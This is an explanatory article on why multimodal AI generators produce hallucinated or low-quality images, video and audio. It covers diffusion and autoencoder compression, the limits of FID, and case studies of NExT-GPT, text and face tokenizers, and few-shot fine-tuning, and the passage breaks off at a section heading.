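# Hallucinated and low-quality output from multimodal generative AI, and the harm of trusting it

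## How multimodal generators work and what counts as a bad output

A multimodal generator is an AI system that outputs images, video or audio, often alongside text. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) also lists music, human motion and three-dimensional objects among the things such systems make from a written request. The output can be false, badly made or both, and it can harm people who rely on it. Developers have blamed these faults on small fine-tuning datasets and weak base models, and some, such as the makers of the research system NExT-GPT, have warned users about harmful output. To judge those explanations, readers need some idea of what each part of a generator does.

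### From a request to a picture

Most multimodal generators consist of an encoder, a language model and a decoder. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a representation, which is a long list of numbers that stands for the input's content. The language model combines that representation with the user's text and computes a second representation of what the output should contain. The decoder turns the second representation into pixels or sound. According to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), models that both read and produce images generally have this structure.

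The parts are often trained separately, so one part cannot directly use the numbers another produces. A projection layer, a small trained network, converts those numbers into a form the next part can use. MiniGPT-4, a system reviewed in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a single trainable layer to carry image representations into a language model.

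Designs differ most in how they produce output. Some systems cut an image into tokens, as a language model does with text, and predict it piece by piece. Others run text and image through one shared network but produce the image by diffusion, which removes noise step by step. A looser arrangement, which *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls shallow fusion, passes the language model's internal representations through a small network, the projection layer, into a separate diffusion generator. This design is attractive because developers can reuse parts that are already trained, as *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains. But mistakes can arise at any stage. The language model may misinterpret the request, the projection layer may lose part of it, or the diffusion generator may be unable to render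 what it receives.

### Diffusion, and the compression around it

Diffusion still underlies leading generators of images, audio and video, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes. Training begins by ruining real pictures. At each step $t$ a program shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds a little random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

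Here $x_{t-1}$ is the picture before the step, $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise from a bell curve, and $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much noise goes in. After enough steps nothing of the picture remains. The steps also collapse into one formula, which lets the program jump straight from the clean picture $x_0$ to any level of damage:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

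The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $(1-\beta)$ up to step $t$, and it falls from almost 1 to almost 0. A neural network receives the damaged picture and the step number, and estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

To generate a picture, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting part of what the network estimates to be noise. The broad layout forms first and the fine detail last. At every step, the network receives a representation of the text request along with the noisy picture.

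The noise estimate, with its sign reversed and divided by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, approximates the score function. This is the gradient of the log probability density, and it points in the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable fastest. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a nudge toward likelier regions. "Likelier" here means closer to the pictures in the training data, and the squared error doesn't measure whether the finished picture is true.

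Running the network dozens or hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that producing 50,000 samples from a pixel-based model takes about five days on one data-centre graphics processor. To reduce this time, they first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Diffusion then runs only on the latent. With eightfold compression along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, and after denoising the decoder restores the full size in a single pass. Developers need to train the autoencoder only once and can reuse it for many different generators.

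But compression discards detail, which limits how good the final image can be. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *TokBench* without generating new images. They collected 6,000 images containing 76,126 pieces of text that a recognition program could read, passed each image through an autoencoder and back, and ran the recognition program again. At 512 by 512 pixels, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL kept 56.9% of the text readable and that of the later FLUX.1-dev kept 87.6%, compared with 96.5% when the images were only resized. For the smallest text, the Stable Diffusion XL figure was 16.5%.

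When Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to the training set of an autoencoder with eightfold compression, the share of readable text rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%. With sixteenfold compression and the original data, it was 3.0%. A garbled label is therefore weak evidence of a small dataset, since compression may be the cause.

An autoencoder can also produce a sharp but incorrect image of a scene. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), a study of generators that simulate how a scene responds to actions, gives the example of a maze absent from the training data. The rebuilt image may show the player and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data.

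### What pretraining and fine-tuning contribute

Developers pretrain a network on broad data until it can produce many kinds of objects, scenes and styles. The result is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, more specific dataset to adapt it to a particular task or look.

Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InsightTok*, used both to build an autoencoder that preserves text and faces. They pretrained it for 200,000 steps on general objectives, then trained it for 40,000 more on selected images with extra penalties for damaged lettering and faces. They then kept the encoder's parameters fixed and fine-tuned the decoder for another 40,000 steps. To generate images, they connected the autoencoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model through a small projection layer. They trained this generator on about 150 million images.

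Freezing a pretrained component saves computation and preserves what it learned, including its faults. If a frozen decoder blurs small lettering, training the projection layer in front of it may give the decoder better input, but it won't change the decoder's own parameters.

### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that conflicts with the request, with source material the system was given, or with the real world, even if it looks plausible. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, counting any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. The survey traces the term in computer vision to super-resolution, the enlarging of small pictures, where the goal was to invent plausible detail.

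Some bad outputs conflict with the request. Chen and colleagues show pears generated from a prompt for peaches, and a triangular clock from a prompt for an oval one.

Some systems work from source material that the user supplies. *Detecting and Mitigating Insertion Hallucination in Video-to-Audio Generation* (2025) describes models that generate soundtracks for silent videos and add speech or music when nothing on screen would produce it. The paper links these additions to training videos with off-screen voices and music. A silent video does not rule out a radio playing out of shot, so some researchers distinguish content that contradicts the source from content that the source merely fails to support. An invented voice is still an error for a user who wanted the sounds of what is on screen.

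An output conflicts with the world if, for example, it shows a laser beam that fails to bend as it enters glass, another of Chen and colleagues' examples, or an ordinary human hand with six fingers. Such a conflict is not a fault if the user asked for something unreal, such as a dragon.

The categories overlap, and tests often cover only some of them. In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 10,000 samples and sorted errors by whether they involved a wrong object, attribute, relation or event. Among samples of generated images, video and audio, 48.1% contained a hallucination. That is not a rate for everyday use, because the generators were mostly older ones, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of the initial samples because annotators disagreed. The checking method can also miss errors about things the prompt never mentioned,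 since for generated media it splits the prompt into separate claims and looks for each in the output.

The term "hallucination" is disputed. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) uses "confabulation" instead. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported a request on the social network Bluesky for the Associated Press's style guide to ban "hallucinate" as an "inaccurate, industry-friendly term". The AP made no immediate change but seemed open to reconsidering.

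Deliberate fakes differ from hallucinations in intent, even when the images would be identical. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, reserves "disinformation" for intentional falsehood and treats AI hallucination as inaccuracy that can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, a search feature that in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Someone who requests a forged photograph of a politician gets the falsehood they asked for, but a hallucination may well mislead the person who made the request before anyone else.

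### Low quality is a separate fault

Low-quality output has visible or audible defects such as blur, distortion, garbled lettering or noise, whether or not it conveys anything false. The term is narrower than "AI slop", which can include material without these defects. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reported that the AP Stylebook's 2026 edition applies "AI slop" to certain kinds of low-quality, mass-produced material.

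Suppose a first-aid teacher asks a multimodal generator for a labelled diagram of a right hand, seen from the palm and showing the bones. The teacher attaches a pencil outline with a cross marking where a cut was, at the base of the thumb. The generator returns a picture with four faults.

| Part of the diagram | What came back | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| View | The back of the hand; the teacher asked for the palm | Hallucination: conflicts with the request |
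| Cross | At the base of the little finger; the outline has it at the thumb | Hallucination: conflicts with source material |
| Thumb | Three finger bones; a human thumb normally has two | Hallucination: conflicts with the world |
| Index finger label | Smeared letters that nobody can read | Low quality |

Only the smeared label looks wrong at a glance. Redrawing it clearly would make the diagram more convincing but no more accurate. A grainy, faint diagram with the correct view, cross and bones would be low-quality but not hallucinated.

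Whether an error is caught also depends on who is looking. The teacher can compare the picture with the request and the outline. A pupil who receives a photocopy has neither, and will notice the extra bone only if they already know some anatomy.

### Why a good score does not make an output true

Developers often grade generators in bulk, and the best-known grade for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. The calculation takes a set of real images and a set of generated ones and runs both through Inception, a network trained to classify pictures, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers called features. It then finds the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud, and computes the distance between the clouds:

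$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_r\Sigma_g}$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. Fréchet Audio Distance applies the same formula to features from a network that processes sound.

Each picture affects the FID only through its small share of an average and a covariance, and the requests are not part of the calculation. Shuffling 10,000 generated pictures among their 10,000 requests would not change the FID, even if the teacher who wanted a hand received a bus. The FID also doesn't measure factual accuracy, because it compares the generated pictures only with other pictures. The same holds for audio, where a set of clips can score well even if one contains a wrong word.

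FID can miss obvious defects, such as unreadable text. Wu and colleagues compared two autoencoders on the same images at 256 by 256 pixels. Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder had a slightly better FID than that of a system called UniTok (7.60 against 7.82), but it kept only 34.2% of the text readable, compared with 44.6% for UniTok's. Yue and colleagues reported an FID of 0.69 for both their autoencoder and an earlier one, but theirs kept 53% of the text readable and the earlier one kept 15%. However, they measured FID and legibility on different image collections.

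FID can also get worse when individual pictures improve. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that extra denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, improved its pictures according to ImageReward, a program that rates images one at a time, but raised FID, where higher is worse. Two thirds of the rise lay along a single direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. As a whole, the set had moved away from the busier reference photographs. The equivalent score for video has long given more weight to the look of single frames than to motion, so a flickering clip can still score well.

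FID can still be useful for comparing two versions of a generator when the question is how closely one set of images resembles another. However, Chen and colleagues found that developers of synthetic medical images also relied mainly on FID and similar general scores, which are too coarse to detect a hallucinated detail in a single scan.

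## NExT-GPT: a system whose authors warned of harmful output

NExT-GPT is a research system from the National University of Singapore that accepts text, pictures, video and sound and can reply in any combination of the four. Wu, Fei and colleagues (2024) presented it in *NExT-GPT* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Near the end of the paper, they warned that it may produce "low-quality or hallucinated content that could be harmful" and blamed the quantity of fine-tuning data and the quality of the base models. The system is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but it is still a useful case because its developers assembled it from published parts, and two of its three decoders have scores of their own. Comparing those scores with the whole system's gives some evidence of whether the explanation is right.

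Earlier systems such as HuggingGPT and Visual-ChatGPT used a language model to direct other models. The language model wrote a caption, and a separate image generator generated an image from it. Wu, Fei and colleagues argued that errors build up when the parts exchange only text, and that nobody had trained the whole system together. In NExT-GPT, they replaced the caption with a learned signal.

### From a request to a decoder

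NExT-GPT first passes the user's pictures, video and sound to ImageBind, a pretrained encoder that handles all three. ImageBind represents a picture patch by patch, but a word usually stands for a whole concept, so the developers added an input projection layer that groups the patches into fewer "concept tokens". Replacing the grouping with a single linear layer lowered the score on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 66.7 to 63.8, and the score for describing sounds from 81.3 to 77.4.

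Vicuna, an open language model with seven billion parameters, processes these tokens along with the user's text. It outputs ordinary text and, where the reply needs other media, a series of signal tokens, which are extra vocabulary items that stand for no word. Pictures, sound and video each have their own set of signal tokens, and if Vicuna produces none of them, none of the three decoders runs. Each signal token also has a hidden state, the list of numbers that Vicuna computes in order to choose the token. The hidden states encode what to generate. In the paper's trials, four signal tokens were enough for a picture and eight for a sound clip, while video needed more.

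An output projection layer then converts the hidden states into the kind of representation a diffusion decoder normally gets from its own text encoder. NExT-GPT has three such layers, one for each decoder: Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images, Zeroscope for video and AudioLDM for audio.

In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user in a bad mood asks for something cheering and receives a video of a puppy in a park. The user didn't mention a puppy or a park. Vicuna added both details to the sentence that introduces the video and encoded them as numbers in the signal tokens. No later step compares the finished video with the sentence.

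### What the developers trained

The developers trained NExT-GPT in three stages, each a single pass through its data. In the first, Vicuna captioned pictures, video clips and sounds, and the developers used the errors in its captions to adjust the input projection while keeping everything else frozen. In the second, they trained only the output side. In the third, they used example conversations to train all the projection layers together with a small adapter inside Vicuna.

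The output stage has the most direct bearing on what a user sees. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three parts. Take a captioned picture, and let $c$ be the caption, $s$ the correct signal tokens and $h$ the representation that comes out of the output projection layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}}=-\log p(s\mid c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}=\|h-g(c)\|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,h)\|^2$$

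The signal loss is high when the model gives the correct signal tokens a low probability. The caption loss is the distance between $h$ and $g(c)$, the representation that the decoder's text encoder computes from the same caption. The denoising loss is the usual diffusion training error, computed on the picture's noisy latent $z_t$ with $h$ as the description. The diffusion network stays frozen.

If the caption loss fell to zero, the decoder would receive exactly what it receives when someone types the caption into Stable Diffusion, so the picture would be only as good. Only the denoising loss uses real pictures. Its error passes back through the frozen network to the projection layer, which can learn to send descriptions that suit the decoder better than those of the original text encoder. In the first version of the paper, Wu, Fei and colleagues (2023) aligned the decoders using captions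 without any pictures or sounds.

Neither loss changes the decoder, as a count of the parameters makes clear.

| Part | Component | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ImageBind | 1.2 billion | Frozen |
| Input projection | Grouping layers | 28 million | Trained |
| Language model | Vicuna | 7 billion | Frozen |
| Adapter in the language model | LoRA | 33 million | Trained |
| Output projection, pictures | Transformer | 31 million | Trained |
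| Output projection, sound | Transformer | 31 million | Trained |
| Output projection, video | Transformer | 32 million | Trained |
| Picture decoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.3 billion | Frozen |
| Video decoder | Zeroscope | 1.8 billion | Frozen |
| Sound decoder | AudioLDM | 975 million | Frozen |

The trained parts add up to $28+33+31+31+32=155$ million parameters and the frozen parts to $1.2+7+1.3+1.8+0.975=12.275$ billion. The trained share is

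$$\frac{0.155}{0.155+12.275}\approx 1.25\%$$

The authors round this to 1%. They can count all of Vicuna as frozen because LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower matrices to it, giving $W+BA$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

The developers present the small number of trained parameters as an advantage because it makes the system cheap to train and easy to extend to new media. But none of the 155 million trained parameters is in the three decoders, which hold about 4.1 billion parameters in total.

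### Five million captions and 5,000 conversations

The amount of data differed greatly between stages. For the first two stages, the developers used just over 3 million captioned pictures from the CC3M collection, about 2 million captioned clips of stock footage from WebVid, and about 46,000 captioned sound clips from AudioCaps. There were about 65 times as many pictures as sound clips.

The third stage used existing instruction datasets, including one with 150,000 examples about pictures, and two that the developers made. For the first of these two, GPT-4 rewrote captions as requests, producing 15,000 examples split evenly between pictures, video and sound. The second contains 5,000 longer conversations in which the two sides switch between kinds of media.

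The developers wrote template dialogues for these conversations, and GPT-4 produced more on over 100 topics. Each conversation has three to seven exchanges. Where one called for a picture, clip or sound, the developers looked for a good match on sites such as YouTube and Flickr, or made one with an AI generator such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion XL. People then inspected the results and removed unsuitable items. The finished set contains about 4,000 each of pictures, videos and sounds.

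Some of the examples used to train NExT-GPT to hold a conversation were AI-generated, and the paper doesn't report how many. If the inspectors missed a malformed hand, the training would have treated it as correct. The decoders were frozen, so they could not learn to draw hands from these pictures, which limits the damage. But a mistake about what to show, such as the wrong tool for a job, could still have influenced the projection layers and the adapter.

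### The warning

The warning takes up two sentences of the paper's impact statement, a short passage on possible effects on society. One sentence contains the diagnosis and the phrase about harmful content. In the other, the authors caution users to "interpret results carefully", to follow the licences and not to use the system commercially. The rest of the statement covers privacy and bias in the data. The 2023 version has a list of limitations between its conclusion and its references, but no impact statement.

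That list of limitations, which the authors kept as an appendix in 2024, explains the causes of error more exactly. The authors connect the quality of the system's generated output to the diffusion model, and they propose retrieving existing pictures as a supplement. They connect the small set of conversations to a different problem, how well the language model understands and follows instructions. On this account, a blurred face comes from the diffusion model, and adding more conversations would not fix it. The impact statement does not separate the two causes, so a user who reads only that could easily suppose that either one might produce any kind of error.

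The warning also lacks an example of a harmful output. In another of the paper's demonstrations, a user is preparing a presentation for a history class, and the system supplies example timelines and pictures of historical figures. Careful interpretation would presumably mean checking the dates on the timeline and the likeness of each figure. A student who needs the pictures probably could not do that from memory. The later section on warnings covers how far such a general caution changes anyone's behaviour.

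### Scores beside those of the decoders alone

If the frozen decoders limit quality, the whole system should score about as well as the decoders do alone. The authors' results allow this comparison for pictures and sound. They used captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and from AudioCaps.

| Output and measure | Decoder alone | NExT-GPT, 2023 | NExT-GPT, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
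| Pictures: FID (lower is better) | 11.21 | 11.28 | 11.18 and 10.07 |
| Sound: Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 23.31 | 23.58 | 23.25 |
| Sound: Fréchet Audio Distance (lower is better) | 1.96 | not reported | 1.74 and 1.68 |
| Sound: Inception Score (higher is better) | 8.13 | 8.35 | 8.67 |

The 2024 paper gives two FID scores for pictures, 11.18 and 10.07. One is zero-shot, meaning that the system had no training on the test collection. The zero-shot score is more likely 11.18, since training on similar pictures normally lowers the FID. But the tables are not quite consistent, because a table of zero-shot video results repeats the video score that belongs with 10.07.

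NExT-GPT's FID of 11.18 is 0.3% below Stable Diffusion's 11.21, which is no real difference. The authors describe their results as a clear improvement over systems without a language model, but that is too strong for this figure. The 2023 version had scored slightly worse than Stable Diffusion. The developers then added the denoising loss and the grouping of patches, among other changes, but kept the same decoder, and the FID fell by a tenth of a point. These results are what one would expect if the decoder limits the score.

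The FID of 10.07 needs more explanation, because it is about 10% lower than the score of Stable Diffusion, the frozen decoder that generated the images. The FID can evidently change even when the decoder doesn't, because it also depends on what the images show. A projection layer that steers Stable Diffusion towards the busy kitchens and street scenes typical of COCO can lower the score without improving how it draws faces.

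The results for sound vary by measure. NExT-GPT beats AudioLDM, its sound decoder, by 0.3% on one Fréchet distance and by 11% or 14% on another, which uses different audio features. AudioCaps supplied both the test and the training captions, which gave the system an advantage it may not have had with pictures. Even so, the results count somewhat against the idea that a shortage of captioned examples was the main constraint. The developers had 65 times as many pictures as sounds to train on, yet the system matched or beat AudioLDM on every sound measure.

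No such comparison is possible for video, because the authors gave no score for Zeroscope alone. NExT-GPT scored better than several other video generators, with an FID of 12.69 against 13.17 for the next best, Make-A-Video.

Wu, Fei and colleagues did not count how many outputs contained something false or something the user had not asked for, so none of these numbers is a hallucination rate. They also did not vary the amount of training data or the decoder, the two causes named in the impact statement. To test these causes directly, they could have trained the system on, for example, a tenth of the captions with the same decoders, and then used a better decoder with the same captions. They suggested that extra signal tokens might help if the system had more data and a stronger diffusion model, but did not test this.

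The researchers came closest to checking outputs against source material when they tested image editing. They gave the system a photograph and a written change, then scored the edited object separately from the background, which should have stayed the same. NExT-GPT's background FID was 14.27 (lower is better), while four specialised editing methods ranged from 1.74 to 20.44. The best of them, DiffEdit, works out which region to change and leaves the rest alone. In NExT-GPT, the photograph reaches the decoder only as a summary in a few signal tokens, so the decoder probably has to redraw much of the background. The background FID doesn't measure how many of the edited photographs had background objects added or removed.

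### The same decoder with a different message

One experiment separates the decoder's effect from that of the earlier components. The authors built a variant, NExT-GPT-caption, in which Vicuna writes an ordinary caption and the same Stable Diffusion model generates an image from it. Any difference in output between the variant and the full system must then come from the decoder's input.

GPT-4 wrote 100 complicated instructions that required some reasoning about what the picture should contain. Five volunteers compared the results from NExT-GPT, the caption variant, HuggingGPT and Visual-ChatGPT. They judged which response followed the instruction, which picture fitted it and which picture had the highest quality. NExT-GPT did best on following instructions and on quality.

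This suggests that part of the problem is the connection between the language model and the decoder, which the impact statement does not mention. If a better message produces a better picture from the same decoder, the decoder was not yet at its limit. Better or more training data might improve the message further, so the finding is consistent with the authors' point about data. The evidence is limited, because the five volunteers were choosing among four systems, and the best of four pictures can still be wrong. The authors also report no measure of how much the volunteers agreed. In a separate evaluation, on a scale from 1 to 10, raters scored NExT-GPT higher for pictures than for video or sound, and slightly lower when a reply mixed several kinds of media.

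The authors also show two examples of errors by caption-based systems, one in the number of objects and the other in their positions. They attribute these errors to Stable Diffusion itself, which they say has difficulty with counting and spatial relations. They argue that signal tokens avoid the problem because the tokens can carry visual information that a caption leaves out.

Those two claims fit together only if the weakness is in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, because NExT-GPT bypasses that encoder but uses the rest of Stable Diffusion unchanged. However, the caption loss trains the projection layer to imitate that encoder's output. If the encoder's representation of "four cups" is vague about the number, the caption loss trains the projection layer to be vague too, and only the denoising loss counteracts this. Training the system with and without the caption loss, then counting the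 cups in its images, would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

### Why a frozen decoder is a ceiling

The message can affect how many cups appear, but it has much less influence over small lettering and small faces, because the autoencoder's decoder produces the finished picture. Whatever Vicuna and the diffusion network compute, that picture is $D(z)$, where $z$ is a latent and $D$ is the decoder. Freezing $D$ therefore fixes the range of pictures it can produce.

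A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents it with 16,384, one forty-eighth as many, in a latent grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. Each cell stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A letter 8 pixels tall is therefore about one cell high, and an "e" and a "c" of that size can end up with almost the same latent. The decoder has to draw something, so it draws the shape that its training makes most plausible.

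Information theory has a general form of this point, called the data processing inequality. If an encoder turns a picture $x$ into a latent $z$, and a decoder uses only $z$ to build a copy $\hat{x}$, then

$$I(x;\hat{x})\le I(x;z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The copy can't reveal more about the original than the latent did. A more powerful decoder may draw crisper letters, but if the latent doesn't distinguish "e" from "c", the decoder is guessing.

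The limit also affects newly generated pictures, even though they have no original to lose detail from, because the diffusion network learned from the latents of real photographs. If the latents of shop signs had lost their smaller letters, the network had no way to learn what those letters look like. *TokBench* makes the same argument about faces, and adds that distorted identities may mislead the generator during training.

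Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* discloses these weaknesses. Its listed limitations include a lossy autoencoder, an inability to render legible text, faces that may not come out properly, and trouble with combinations such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, the card for an earlier release, lists the same limitations. The user in the history demonstration was therefore asking for timelines, which consist largely of dates and labels, from a decoder documented as unable to render legible text.

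### Measuring the ceiling

Reconstruction tests such as TokBench estimate this ceiling by encoding a real picture with an autoencoder and decoding it again. They measure the encoder and decoder together, and a different latent might have produced a better copy. But a diffusion network learns to produce latents like the encoder's, so the results are a fair guide to the best a generator can do.

TokBench covers 17,700 faces as well as lettering. Wu and colleagues ran each original face and its copy through a face recognition network and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. A value of 1 means the network detected no difference between the faces, and unrelated faces score near 0.

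| Autoencoder | Readable text, 256 pixels | Readable text, 1,024 pixels | Face similarity, 256 pixels | Small faces only, 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34.2% | 67.8% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 67.0% | 89.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 75.9% | 93.1% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Resizing only | 93.0% | 97.6% | 0.93 | 0.85 |

At 256 pixels, a small face that has been through Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder has a similarity of 0.18 to the person in the photograph, which is close to the score a recognition program would give a stranger. Resizing alone leaves a similarity of 0.85, so the small size of the picture is not the main reason. The copy may still look like a good face, which would make it a hallucination with no visible defect.

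Wu and colleagues did not test the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The most similar one in the table is Stable Diffusion XL's, which also compresses eightfold along each side and keeps four numbers per cell. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev compress eightfold too but keep sixteen numbers per cell, which helps to explain why so much more of the image survives. At 1,024 pixels, FLUX.1-dev comes within five percentage points of simple resizing. Replacing the decoder would thus have greatly improved the best output NExT-GPT could produce, which more conversation data could not have done. The NExT-GPT paper was right to blame the base models for the problems with lettering and faces.

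Video autoencoders have to compress time as well as space. The best ones Wu and colleagues tested at 256 pixels, those of HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, kept about 61% of the text readable, compared with 88% for resizing alone. In the Cosmos family of autoencoders, doubling the compression along each side and over time, within the same architecture, reduced the share of readable text from 45% to 19%. Step-Video's autoencoder kept 54% at that higher level, so a designer can recover much of the loss by other means. Wu and colleagues did not test Zeroscope.

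The TokBench scores also miss some flaws. A copy with washed-out colours or the wrong contrast can keep every word readable, and its score would not drop.

### Later generators and the parts they train

NExT-GPT used existing decoders unchanged. Many later systems instead predict a picture token by token, and their developers train the component that turns pictures into tokens and back. This component, called a tokenizer, is an autoencoder whose latent consists of entries from a fixed list. It can compress a picture even more than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder does. InsightTok (Yue and colleagues, May 2026) represents a 512-by-512-pixel picture with 1,024 tokens from a list of 16,384. Each token takes 14 bits, so the whole picture takes 1,792 bytes, about 1/440 of its uncompressed size.

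Yue and colleagues argue that ordinary training wastes part of this small budget. The usual losses average the error over the whole picture, and a label that covers 1% of the area contributes about 1% of the average. They therefore added two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$$

To compute the text term, a program finds the lettering in a training picture and cuts out the same region from the original and the copy. A text recognition network processes both regions, and the loss measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. A smudge that turns an "e" into a "c" changes few pixels but should change those features a lot. The face term works the same way with a face recognition network, after the program has lined up the eyes, nose and mouth. The constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$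 set how much each term counts.

The results on the TokBench pictures at 512 pixels compare as follows with those of the tokenizers from two unified models, Meta's Chameleon (2024) and Emu3.5 (2025).

| Tokenizer | Readable text | Smallest text only | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 11.6% | 0.6% | 0.28 |
| Emu3.5 | 41.5% | 13.0% | 0.30 |
| InsightTok | 53.1% | 16.4% | 0.36 |

InsightTok has a shorter list of tokens than Emu3.5, which uses 131,072, so a longer list doesn't explain its lead. The earlier autoencoder from the LlamaGen system, which kept only 15% of the text readable, has the same list size and compression as InsightTok. Wu and colleagues gained only a point or two when they added text-rich pictures to the training data of an otherwise unchanged autoencoder. The choice of training loss seems to matter more here than the number of examples, although Yue and colleagues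 changed the data as well as the loss, by selecting pictures rich in text and faces.

They then ran the kind of comparison that is missing from the NExT-GPT paper. They trained two picture generators in the same way, following the design of Janus-Pro, a unified model that DeepSeek released in 2025. One used InsightTok and the other used LlamaGen's tokenizer. The InsightTok version produced clearer text and more faithful faces. With everything else held constant, the component that turns tokens into pixels affected the quality of new pictures as well as copies.

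The InsightTok decoder is still finished before the generator uses it, so it still limits how good the generator's images can be. It is weakest on small lettering, partly by design. Yue and colleagues weight each piece of text by its share of the picture's area, because tiny letters are so hard to rebuild that their errors would otherwise dominate the training. In the test, five out of six of the smallest words were still unreadable.

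Yue and colleagues present text and faces as specific failures of one component, the tokenizer, and give a score for each. This is more useful than a general caution about hallucinated content because readers know to check small print and background faces first. It doesn't help them catch a clearly printed but wrong date, since the tokenizer affects whether the digits are legible but the digits themselves come from the language model.

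## Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a handful of images

NExT-GPT's developers froze its picture decoder, so training on their 5,000 conversations could not damage it. Many people do retrain that part of a generator, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on a few photographs of a pet, a backpack or a face. The sharing site Civitai holds tens of thousands of adapted models. *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) followed such training from start to finish. The generated pictures improved, then filled with noise, then became clean again as the model began to copy its training photographs.

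### DreamBooth and the similarity score

The experiment used DreamBooth, a method by Ruiz and colleagues that teaches a text-to-image model one new subject from a few photographs. Every photograph gets the same caption, in which a made-up word stands for the subject. Training adjusts most of the diffusion network's parameters with the ordinary denoising loss. A user can then put the made-up word into any prompt, for example to request an image of the photographed backpack in the snow.

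Training on one backpack can make the model forget what other backpacks look like. DreamBooth therefore adds a second loss, computed on pictures of ordinary backpacks that the base model generated before training. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) used real portraits from Flickr instead of pictures generated by the model. After only a few training steps, the model could no longer draw "a man" or "a woman" properly, because the portraits differed too much from what it had previously produced for those words.

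Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity with DINO, a network that describes a picture by a list of features. They averaged the similarity between the features of each generated picture and those of the training photographs, so a higher score means a closer resemblance. With a single training photograph, an exact copy would get the highest possible score, so the measure can't distinguish a good likeness from a reproduction.

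### Similarity rises, falls and rises again

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity rose quickly over the first training iterations, then fell as noisy patterns spread across the generated pictures. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this the corruption stage. With further training the patterns faded and similarity recovered, but by then the model could produce only copies of its training photographs.

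Using more photographs delayed the noise and made it milder. But the usual recipe adds training steps for every photograph, which can easily cancel that benefit. The researchers' default was 200 steps per photograph for objects and 250 for faces, so five pictures of a face got 1,250 steps. At 250 steps per photograph, they found that the corruption generally worsened as the number of photographs grew.

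### Why a narrow model leaves noise behind

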